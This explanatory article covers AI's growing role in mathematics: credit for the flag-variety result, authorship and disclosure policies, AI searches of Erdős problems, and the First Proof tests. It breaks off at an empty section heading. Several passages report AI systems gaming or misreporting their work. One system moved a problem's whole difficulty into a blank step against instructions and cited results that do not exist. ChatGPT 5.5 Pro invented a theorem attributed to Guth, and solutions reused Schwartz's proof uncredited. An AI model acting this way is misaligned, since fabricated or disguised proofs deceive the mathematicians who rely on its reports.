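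But they need not have the same shape. The simplest flag variety is a sphere, and the space of degree-2 maps from a sphere to a sphere differs from the limiting space even by the rough measure of shape mentioned above. So these spaces match the limiting space early by one measure but not by another, a weaker result than Quanta Magazine's account suggests. Bryan and colleagues conjecture that the spaces do match the limit by a further measure, rational cohomology.

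### From the simple case to the general one

The group used Gemini and two systems built on it. One was Deep Think, which the public could use. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, judged the public version a potentially helpful research assistant with limited creativity. The other was FullProof, an unpublished system for mathematics that Salafatinos had developed. None of them had access to the internet. The work went as follows:

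1. Bryan, Elek and Vakil conjectured the counting formula, after collecting numerical evidence with a conventional algebra program.
2. The group wrote a series of problems that led up to the conjecture. An early one asked for the number of maps with degrees 2 and 3, as in the example above.
3. The AI systems solved the three-dimensional case for all permitted degrees. They could not prove the full conjecture, even with their earlier solutions in the prompt.
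4. The mathematicians studied these solutions and found a step that they could see how to generalize.
5. They wrote new problems that hinted at the general strategy, and the systems produced a complete proof of the counting formula.
6. The systems then extended the argument to the stronger theorem about classes.

The decisive step is in the FullProof proof that the preprint reprints. FullProof fixed the three polynomials for the line and counted the triples that could describe the plane. If the line's polynomials have no common factor, the count is q^(2b − a), where q is the size of the number system, a is the line's degree and b is the plane's. In the example this is 2⁴ = 16, and half of those triples are excluded because they have a common factor of their own. The formula depends only on the degrees, not on how the line moves. FullProof used this fact in its calculation but didn't comment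 on it.

The mathematicians saw that the same should hold at every level of a longer flag. They could then build the flag one level at a time and multiply the counts. Apart from powers of q, the factors are q − 1, q² − 1 and so on up to qⁿ − 1, and their product is the number of invertible n×n matrices, again apart from a power of q. One of the later prompts was to count the ways to extend a given map by one level. A single formula can give this count only if it is the same for every map, so the prompt already contained much of the new idea.

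Near the end, the group asked whether a stronger theorem about shape might hold. The model gave degree-2 maps as a counterexample. Bryan and his coauthors checked this with their own argument, which did not closely follow the model's. They wrote the paper from scratch, except for the AI output in an appendix, and some of their proofs resemble the AI's only in outline. A referee later noticed that one argument worked only for certain number systems, and the revised version fixes it.

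### Three answers to Vakil's question

Vakil asked Kakaes, "Who is that idea due to?" and did not settle on an answer. At first he believed he would have found the proof given enough time. Then he said he wasn't sure, and that very possibly there would have been no paper without the AI.

Credit could go to whoever first wrote the idea down. The AI systems wrote the key observation before anyone in the group had made it, but only for three-dimensional space and in different terms. People came up with the general statement. Both had a predecessor, a theorem that Benson Farb and Jesse Wolfson published in 2016, which implies one special case of the general statement and has a similar proof. Bryan and his coauthors are certain that Gemini's training data included this work, but they found no close match between the model's output and any earlier source. Their best judgment is that the model combined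 retrieval with some innovation, though they allow that a later discovery could overturn this conclusion.

People can also lose track of where their ideas came from. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford describes a mathematician who forgets a conversation and later "independently" rediscovers an idea from it. Juhász compares this to an LLM with the conversation in its training data. Writing an idea down first is also weak evidence of understanding it. AlphaEvolve, for example, wrote out the right permutations for the hypercubes, then dropped them because they scored badly.

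Crediting whoever recognized the idea's importance fits this case better, because the mathematicians could generalize the simple proof after reading it, while the systems had the same proof and could not. But a strict version of this rule would give a student no credit for a proof whose importance only the supervisor saw, and mathematicians don't treat students that way. Vakil gives most weight to the model's proof of the simpler case, which he calls "the real thing".

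Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a stricter measure of the human contribution. Guo would subtract everything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit what remains, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. Vakil and his colleagues do well on this measure because no system got from the simple case to the general one without their hint. But the standard tools keep changing, so a paper would lose merit with every new model unless it were judged against the tools available when the work was done.

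The remaining option is to credit whoever takes responsibility for the proof's correctness. Here that is clearly the five authors, who accept it in the usual way. This rule is easy to apply, but it can reward people who contributed nothing else. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, imagines a student who seems to do half the work on a joint paper by email but was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. The post argues that the student should come off the author list, although it would feel strange to call the paper the work of one person. Being willing to vouch for the result would not earn the student a place on that list.

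Authors should therefore have to take responsibility for a paper, but who takes responsibility is a poor guide to where the ideas came from. The fairest account of Vakil's case is that a model found the key step in a special case and people saw that the step was general. A paper can explain this in a paragraph, but not in its list of authors.

### What papers disclose

Bryan and his coauthors wrote several such paragraphs. Their introduction has a section on the role of AI, and the appendices give the order of events, sample prompts and FullProof's complete proof of the three-dimensional case. Readers can use this material to judge the model's contribution, although outsiders can't rerun FullProof.

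Wouter van Doorn is just as open about AI's role in his work. He works in customer service, almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, and solves Erdős problems in his spare time. He told Quanta Magazine that "a lot of my recent papers should be mostly credited to AI" because the ideas were not his. He digests what the model has written, simplifies it and generalizes it, and he considers his final proofs easier to read than ChatGPT's. Vakil's group did something similar, but van Doorn gives himself less credit for it.

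OpenAI took another approach in May 2026, when its paper on the unit distance problem, a 1946 question about points on a flat surface, named only "OpenAI" as author. After the blog Computational Complexity named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result belonged to the whole company. The blog accepted this and compared the paper to the Higgs boson paper credited to the "ATLAS Collaboration". But that paper lists its nearly three thousand authors at the end, and the blog suggested that OpenAI do the same if it published in a journal. One reader dismissed the company's reason for leaving out the names as marketing.

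The blog would treat a model as a tool once the public can use it. A mathematician who solves a problem with it should then disclose its role but not add the company as a coauthor. The flag variety preprint happens to fit this rule. Salafatinos, who built the unreleased FullProof, is an author, and the authors cite Deep Think as they would any other software.

Naming the company on a paper also gives no credit to the people whose work the model drew on. The blog Silicon Reckoner quotes Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University, who listed "inadequate attribution of related ideas" among the worries raised by the unit distance result. A more heated dispute followed OpenAI's September announcement about fluid equations, which the company made after hearing rumors of progress by two other mathematicians. Juhász argues that critics mixed up two complaints. He thinks racing a rival is common in mathematics,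 but failing to credit ideas or misusing what someone said in confidence is unacceptable whoever does it.

### The rules on AI authors

Most publishers have adopted the responsibility test. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before peer review, gave a similar reason when it ruled out AI authors in early 2023, according to infoDOCKET's *AI* (2023). *Policies on Generative AI for Scholarly Writing* shows that arXiv also requires authors to report significant use of generative AI and holds each of them fully responsible for the paper's contents. The Association for Computing Machinery excludes AI authors "under any conditions".

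A company is harder to rule out as an author because, unlike a model, it can sign a contract and declare a conflict of interest. Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* would exclude companies by requiring all listed authors to be real people. Similarly, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, calls for careful disclosure and for "affirming the humanity of authorship", according to the summary in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

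In 2026 arXiv began to penalize authors for submitting unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear proof of it, such as references to papers that don't exist. arXiv typically holds all coauthors responsible if they agreed to be listed, but it would not suspend a collaboration of thousands for one member's submission. It describes the penalty as enforcement of existing policy.

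Disclosure is much less consistent. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, went through all 152 papers that appeared on arXiv in two fields, classical analysis and representation theory, during one week of September 2026:

| Statement about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
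| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

De Bie suspects that the true share of papers that used AI for mathematics is higher than a third. It could well be, since more than half of the papers have no statement on AI use, and 53 of the 67 that have one report mathematical use. The sample is small, covering only two fields and one week, but the proportions were nearly the same in both fields.

De Bie also wrote to the authors, and several promised to add a statement. Some refused to name the model they had used. Guo has some sympathy with them and would like papers to describe what the tools did without advertising a product. De Bie wants authors to name the model, say which theorem or lemma it helped with and how, and disclose any funding or early access from an AI company. Springer, one of the largest scientific publishers, has told the editors of a journal whose board includes De Bie that it will require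 AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

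## Trying AI on long lists of open problems

Ernest Ryu and Ravi Vakil each used AI to answer a single question, but AI also makes it practical to search a list of hundreds of open problems for any it can solve. Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", which he called tedious and thankless work that people don't want to do. His warning that many failures go unreported applies especially to this kind of search, because someone who tries 500 problems and solves three will usually announce only the three.

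Nobody can tell how good a model is or what a solution costs without knowing the number of attempts. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results from one of its models. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding them at about $2,000 in total, or $200 each. But Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that it did not disclose how many. If there were ten failures at the same price, each solution cost $400, and if there were 990, each cost $20,000.

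In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao listed four weaknesses in the evidence from announced AI solutions. People announce successes but not failures, they often leave out the costs, outsiders can't tell how much the model's users helped it, and the solution may already have been in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes this list and calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". It adds that hardly anyone compares different models on the same problems.

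### Thomas Bloom's collection

The list AI users have searched most is erdosproblems.com, a website run by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester. Paul Erdős scattered his questions over more than 1,000 papers and many letters, often with cash prizes of $10 to thousands of dollars. Bloom, who works on similar mathematics, found it hard to keep track of which had been solved. In early 2023 he began collecting them for his own use, and he put them online mainly so he could read the list wherever he was. ChatGPT wrote the code for the site. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question.

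In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section, where professionals and amateurs began to discuss the problems. On 31 October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. When Quanta Magazine wrote about the site in the summer of 2026, it listed 652 open problems and 565 solved ones.

"Open" means less on this site than it usually does in mathematics. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* defines the label as meaning roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Some of the problems are famous and have resisted decades of work, while others may have had no serious attempt since Erdős wrote them down.

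The problems suit language models partly because the list varies so much in difficulty that a model with uneven abilities can probably solve something on it. Most of the questions are also in number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging things) and graph theory (the study of networks), where LLMs have done better than in other fields. And many take only a line to state. Problem 364, for example, is about powerful numbers, whose prime factors all appear at least twice. The numbers 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 9 = 3 × 3 are powerful and consecutive. Erdős conjectured that there are never three in a row, and in August 2026 the question was still open.

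Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* adds the simpler reason that there are so many open problems. A company can run its model on the whole list, and a hobbyist can pick some at random.

### How two hobbyists worked through the list

Bloom was surprised that most of the new AI solutions until May 2026 came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots rather than from the companies. Two of the most successful were Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge. They met on an online AI forum and, in December 2025, began feeding batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2.

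They soon noticed that the model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. So they hid this, which Barreto describes as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". It is not certain why this helps. Models learn from text that treats open problems as out of reach, so a model told that a problem is open may be more likely to survey partial results than to attempt a proof.

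A model that treats a problem as easy may also write a bad proof, so Price pasted the solution into a new chat and asked the model to look for errors. He repeated this until he had a solution that seemed to work. He was doing by hand the same generate-and-criticize cycle that Huang and Yang automated for Olympiad problems.

Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself. With Barreto's help, he found mathematicians who were able and willing to do so. For some proofs they used Aristotle, an AI system from the start-up Harmonic that translates proofs into Lean. One of their better results, on Problem 1196, led to a paper in May 2026 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University and others. The problem is about how large a primitive set can be. A primitive set is one in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}.

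This procedure guards fairly well against incorrect proofs, but not against the possibility that somebody had already published a proof.

### Old solutions and new ones

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had located existing solutions in papers by other people. The claim drew a backlash, and Weil deleted the post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

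The searches were still useful because they let Bloom correct the status of problems that people might otherwise have spent months on. OpenAI's later paper on GPT-5 describes this work as a literature search, as a careful post would have done. It reports that the model also found partial progress on ten other problems and corrected a misprint in Problem 1041.

Price and Barreto made a similar mistake more innocently. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed an LLM had, for the first time, solved an Erdős problem entirely on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

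Checking the logic with a second chatbot or Lean could not have prevented this, because a proof of a theorem from 1977 is as valid as a proof of a new one. The earlier solution can also be somewhere other than a research paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions Problem 397, which turned out to have appeared in 2012 on the test that selects China's Olympiad team.

By 4 January 2026 Price and Barreto had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the argument, Aristotle confirmed that it was valid, and another regular on the site, the software engineer Nat Sothanaphan, had ChatGPT write up the result. It was a success, although *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as minor and the methods as known. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics.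 Will it conquer the field?* also reports that some of the pair's solutions reused techniques from the literature.

Even a finding of "no earlier proof" is provisional, since it depends on how hard people have looked. Google DeepMind's count of its own new solutions shrank after people found earlier proofs for some of them.

### Four tests that counted the failures

In January 2026 a team of 24 led by Google DeepMind published *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the first large test with a known number of attempts. The team ran a system built on Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The system checked its own answers and passed 212 candidates to human experts. The experts judged 63 of them technically correct, but only 13 of those meaningfully answered the question.

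The other 50 or so proofs were correct but worthless, because the wording of the problems allowed answers that their authors never intended. For instance, if a question about pairs of numbers doesn't require the two numbers to be different, a model may answer it with pairs of equal numbers, which leaves the intended problem unsolved. Among several hundred problems, such loopholes are common enough to outnumber the real solutions.

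Some of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. In early February the team reclassified its solution to Problem 935 as a rediscovery, which left five new solutions and eight old ones. Quanta Magazine later gave the count as four and nine. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without any sign of doing so.

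A separate DeepMind team avoided part of this checking by having its system write proofs in Lean. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, started from all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and DeepMind staff had by then translated into Lean. For each one, the system received a file with the statement and a gap where the proof should go. It then worked in a loop:

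1. Gemini writes part of a proof and may leave some steps blank.
2. Lean reports any errors, and Gemini revises the draft.
3. AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialized theorem prover, tries to fill in the blank steps or show that they are false.
4. A cheaper model compares unfinished drafts, and the system builds on the more promising ones.

An evolutionary search needs a score for partial progress, which the comparison in step 4 provides. The system stopped working on a statement after 3,000 rounds by Gemini.

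The system settled nine of the 353 statements. One of them, Problem 125, is about numbers that we can write in base 3 with only the digits 0 and 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and numbers that we can write in base 4 with only those digits (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). Adding a number from one collection to a number from the other can give every whole number up to 61, but not 62 or 63. This is because 40 and 21 add up to only 61, and the next numbers in the two collections are 81 and 64. A similar gap appears wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. The system's proof uses these gaps to show that the sums make up as small a share as we like of the whole numbers up to certain limits.

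The nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, four of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider unambiguously settled. The status of a fifth, Problem 741, depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The system settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and proved only a variant of Problem 138, so both problems are still open.

Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem, but note that this excludes the cost of searching the whole list. If each of the 353 searches had cost roughly $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solved problems. The real figure may be higher, since failed searches ran until they reached the limit.

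The researchers also looked at a sample of the failures. Often the system had moved the whole difficulty of the problem into one blank step that restated the original question in slightly different words, even when it had been instructed not to. In other drafts, it had left steps blank and labeled them as established results that did not exist. Lean rejects any proof with a blank step, but a tired reader might have missed either flaw in an ordinary written proof.

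Bloom and Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, ran a smaller but better controlled test in the late summer of 2026. Bloom had criticized the use of his site as a benchmark because the problems differ so much in difficulty and importance. For this test he chose the 68 most difficult and interesting conjectures that remained. He judged that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with no human help, a $300 budget and a 72-hour limit, and had to submit their proofs in Lean.

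A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but counting all 68 attempts at $300 each, the price per solution comes to about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that this may still be modest for an important open problem.

They then let the same model try again with larger budgets. It solved three more, and the total bill rose to more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five. For some conjectures, repeated attempts gave consistent results. The model solved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four. It also completed between two and five attempts at each of 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved, 172 attempts in total. So for most of these problems, a few more tries at this price would probably not have helped.

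One of the extra solutions was to Problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and which he called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which are all below 8. Erdős conjectured that N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the second example, N is 7 and 2ⁿ is 16, so the fraction is about 44%. For large n, mathematicians had found sets that lower it to about 22%. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be as small as we like, so the conjecture is false.

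On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released by far the largest set of results, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. This time the company published the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, so mathematicians had little opportunity to give hidden help during the work.

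The release therefore addresses several of Tao's complaints. But the three-hour figure is again an average over results, so it excludes the time spent on more than 3,600 problems for which OpenAI released nothing.

| Test | Tried | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 problems | 4 new solutions, 9 old ones found | 0.6% new, 1.9% in all |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Lean statements | 9 settled | 2.5% |
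| Epoch AI and Bloom, September 2026 | 68 hard conjectures | 2 settled | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems | 372 solved or advanced | about 9% |

### Why the percentages don't form a trend

The models certainly improved over these nine months, but the rise from under 1% to 9% in the last column doesn't measure by how much.

The lists were too different for their success rates to show which system is better. DeepMind also ran its May system, unchanged, on 492 conjectures about number sequences from an online encyclopedia. It proved 44 of them, or 9%, which is more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements. A rate of 3% on conjectures that Bloom picked for their difficulty is a greater achievement than 9% on a list with many easy questions. The 4,000 problems in OpenAI's test came from many areas of mathematics and theoretical computer science, and no one has tried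 the other systems on them.

Each round of solutions also removed some of the easiest Erdős problems from the list, so a system that started in August had a harder list than one that started in January. A later model could therefore be much better and still have a lower success rate.

The tests also differ in what they count as a success. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 372 includes problems on which the model made "substantial progress" without solving them. Adamczewski and Bloom gave no credit for partial results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating the 13 out of 700 in DeepMind's January test as a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions that the system only located, and some of the 700 problems were not really open. Leaving out the located solutions would correct the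 first fault, but the 700 would still include problems that were not really open.

Withdrawals matter less so far. The day after its October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Even if this removed three problems from the count, the share would only fall from 9.3% to 9.2%. The episode shows that one error can affect several papers when a model's papers build on each other. OpenAI has released Lean versions of many of the proofs, and those are safe from errors of this kind.

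On the other hand, because the models had to use Lean, the rates from May and September may understate what they could do in ordinary mathematical prose. A model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean within the budget, especially if the proof relies on standard theorems that nobody has yet added to Lean's library.

A mathematician can't use any of these percentages to predict whether AI will solve a particular problem. The most helpful comparison would be to repeat the September test with newer models on those of the 68 conjectures that are still open. This would measure improvement on a fixed set of problems at a fixed price.

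### What is left of the problems

When Bloom started the site, he hoped that modern methods would clear away the more obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". AI has since cleared away many of them. According to Bloom, many of the problems AI solved had been forgotten until his site revived interest, and the solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques. The exceptions, he says, are a few famous problems, including the unit distance problem. The 68 conjectures in the September test are his attempt to identify the core.

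Using AI on these problems has also changed who works on them. Wouter van Doorn, who solves them in his spare time, used to struggle with mathematics alone and now gets invitations to collaborate. He thinks LLMs are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but he compares himself to someone who plays the piano for pleasure and has no use for a machine that plays it better. Tao has stepped back from the site to get other work done.

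Noga Alon of Princeton University has solved a few dozen Erdős problems over several decades, but he has now stopped working on them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. Alon isn't hostile to AI, and he expects many and perhaps most good mathematicians to use it. The answer to an obscure Erdős problem was seldom important. The problem was worth solving partly because it was hard, and that reason disappears if a chatbot might solve it overnight.

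## Testing AI on unpublished research questions

First Proof, the project behind the February test in Quanta Magazine's feature, uses questions that mathematicians have recently answered but not yet published. The organizers know that each question has a fairly short proof, and no model can have had access to it. Open problems are awkward tests for AI because nobody knows in advance how hard they are, and a model's answer may turn out to be in an old paper.

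*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) divides mathematical research into choosing questions, developing the definitions and theories needed to approach them, and proving the answers. The project tests only the proving, which leaves out much of the work. For example, Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics for them.

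The organizers don't yet know how to test the other parts of research. One of them, Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI has shown aptitude only for proving, Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, an article for Harvard University. A colleague of Srivastava's used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months, and one of them was really good.

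Keeping the questions secret takes care, since anyone who tries one on a commercial chatbot gives the company a copy. When the organizers tested their first questions, Google kept such chats for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30. For later batches, the organizers used a service that kept nothing. Each question can also be used only once, because future models can train on the published answer.

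### Ten questions in February

The organizers posted the first ten questions on 5 February 2026 and released the answers at the end of 13 February. Each proof was about five pages or less. Problem 4 is about a way of combining two polynomials of the same degree whose roots are all real numbers. For quadratics, the squares of the distances between the roots add, so combining a polynomial whose roots are 3 apart with one whose roots are 4 apart gives one whose roots are 5 apart (3² + 4² = 5²). At higher degrees there are more distances, and a formula condenses them into one number. The question was whether the combined polynomial's number is always at least the sum of the original two polynomials' numbers.

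Anyone could take part, using any AI system. The organizers didn't enforce any rules or grade the answers. Mathematicians discussed the answers on a public message board.

OpenAI tried all ten questions with an unreleased model that was still in training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that at least five of the proofs, including the one for Problem 4, were probably correct. It had also believed its proof for Problem 2 was correct, until the official comments and other mathematicians' analysis showed that it was wrong.

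It was harder to tell how much of the work was the model's own. First Proof called for systems to work without human help with any mathematical idea or with finding the core of a problem. OpenAI described its supervision as limited, but its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. They also asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts.

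An expert who suggests retrying a strategy may add no new idea, but still tells the model which of its ideas seem promising. Ernest Ryu gave ChatGPT this kind of help with Nesterov's method, and it mattered a great deal. Readers couldn't judge how much it mattered to OpenAI's results, because the company published an appendix of prompts meant to "simulate" its staff's interactions with the model instead of the complete transcripts First Proof had requested. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

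Google DeepMind's team did publish its prompts and outputs. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team pasted the ten questions unchanged into Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini. The team then used a second, fixed prompt to have Gemini check each answer and format it as a paper. Nobody intervened, even to ask about a step they didn't understand. The team emailed the results to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline.

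Aletheia answered six questions and gave no solution to the other four. Most of the experts the team consulted judged all six answers correct, but the six were selected from the output of two versions of Aletheia. One version got four right and the other five, and the team used its own expertise to choose between their answers. The human role was therefore much smaller than in OpenAI's attempts, and outsiders could see what it was.

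Five of the seven experts who read Aletheia's answer to Problem 8 accepted it. None of the seven found an error, but some thought one step was too sketchy for the answer to count as "publishable after minor revisions".

The two companies' lists together cover eight of the ten questions. In the blog post that Quanta Magazine quotes, Daniel Litt estimated that all the attempts combined had solved six to eight. He had expected two or three. Litt had been testing language models on mathematics since 2020, so the fact that his forecast was far too low is better evidence of rapid progress than the total, which combines the successes of many attempts and includes unreleased models. When the organizers gave the best public models a single try, the models struggled with many of the questions.

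### Stricter rules in June

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers ran every system themselves for the second batch. Each system had to use publicly available models and work on all ten problems for at most 24 hours without further input. The longest human proof was now eight pages. In late April, the problems' authors had tested several public models on them for up to 30 minutes each, and none had solved any of the final ten.

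Thirty expert referees met at Harvard for two days to grade the 39 solutions. They knew each solution only by an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and the referees' own names are secret. At least two referees read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it and wouldn't need to check the correction. This test made more precise the standard that had divided readers of Aletheia's solution to Problem 8.

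A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions:

| System | Passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. Errors in OpenAI's service kept ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved, so ProofCouncil might otherwise have done better. Technical faults also damaged Momus's run. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians, and concluded that the models fell short of top mathematicians.

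### A new proof, a partial answer and a complete failure

The most impressive solution was ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5, which concerns a string that is fixed at both ends and shaken at random along its whole length. Wherever the string passes through height zero, it gets a sudden upward push. The problem was to prove or disprove that the string has at most one long-run pattern, meaning a set of probabilities for its possible shapes that stays the same as time passes.

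The usual methods fail because the push is so abrupt. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to prove that there is at most one pattern, by studying the string's behavior over very long times. ProofCouncil instead divided time into short steps and used a recent theorem to control the total effect of the pushes, which let it treat them as a small change to a string that is only shaken. It showed that any set of shapes with probability zero in the long run for that simpler string also has probability zero at any later time for the pushed one. This intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the mathematicians' own, and a classical argument then shows that there is at most one pattern. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

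ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof, but the crucial step was wrong. It cited a theorem as if it held for every starting shape, when the theorem holds only for almost every one.

An answer could pass without being complete. Problem 3 starts with weights that add up to 1. We keep each weight independently with probability p and add up the ones we keep. The task is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p.

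Two small examples rule out many values of p. With two equal weights and p = 0.6, the total reaches 0.6 only if we keep both, which has probability 0.36. The same example rules out every p between 1/2 and 1. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, we need to keep at least two, which has probability 0.352, and this example rules out every p between 1/3 and 1/2.

The values of p up to 1/3 are much harder, and the people who posed the problem had only part of the answer. They had linked the question to a conjecture almost 40 years old and used a known partial result to settle it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed this connection. It proved the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a family of values that appears to be new, 2/7, 2/9 and so on. The referees passed this incomplete answer, so it counts as one of the six.

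No AI system solved Problem 4. The task was to prove a limit on the sizes of two four-dimensional boxes when one can be mapped onto the other without increasing the area of any surface. Larry Guth of MIT had found the proof as a postdoc, in about two weeks of part-time work. ProofCouncil made some progress and reported that it had not finished. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Momus began with two inequalities that can't be right, because doubling the size of both boxes multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32.

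ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem, attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, and deduced the result from it in a few lines. That theorem was essentially the statement the model had been asked to prove.

### Missing credit and poor writing

Invented or misapplied references were the most damaging errors because they tended to appear at the hardest step. The referees noticed that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail, and one even justified the equation (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. For the difficult step, the solutions often gave only a citation or the words "standard arguments". A reader who checks only some of the steps could easily overrate such a solution.

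Other solutions were correct but used people's ideas without credit. Problem 2 was a variation on a question about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. In 2025 Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that the strip's length must be more than √3 times its width. For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a surface of triangles that can stretch and shrink in certain ways, so that the published theorem did not apply directly.

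Three systems solved the new version, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and used the same terms, such as "T-patterns", and the same labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite it. The UCLA solution cited two older papers but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz only as background for a different part of the argument.

The referees still had to pass these solutions because the rules required a grade of at least minor revisions for any comprehensible and correct proof, however bad its citations or writing. This is reasonable for a measure of mathematical ability, but it means that a pass doesn't make a solution ready for a journal. Abouzaid and colleagues write that ProofCouncil's version would probably have been rejected immediately if a person had submitted it. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math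 test yet*, Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organizer, said that one might call such omissions plagiarism in a human.

Credit is also hard to add afterward. A specialist can recognize borrowed labels, but a mathematician from another field who asks a chatbot for a proof may not know whose work the proof contains.

### What the extra money buys

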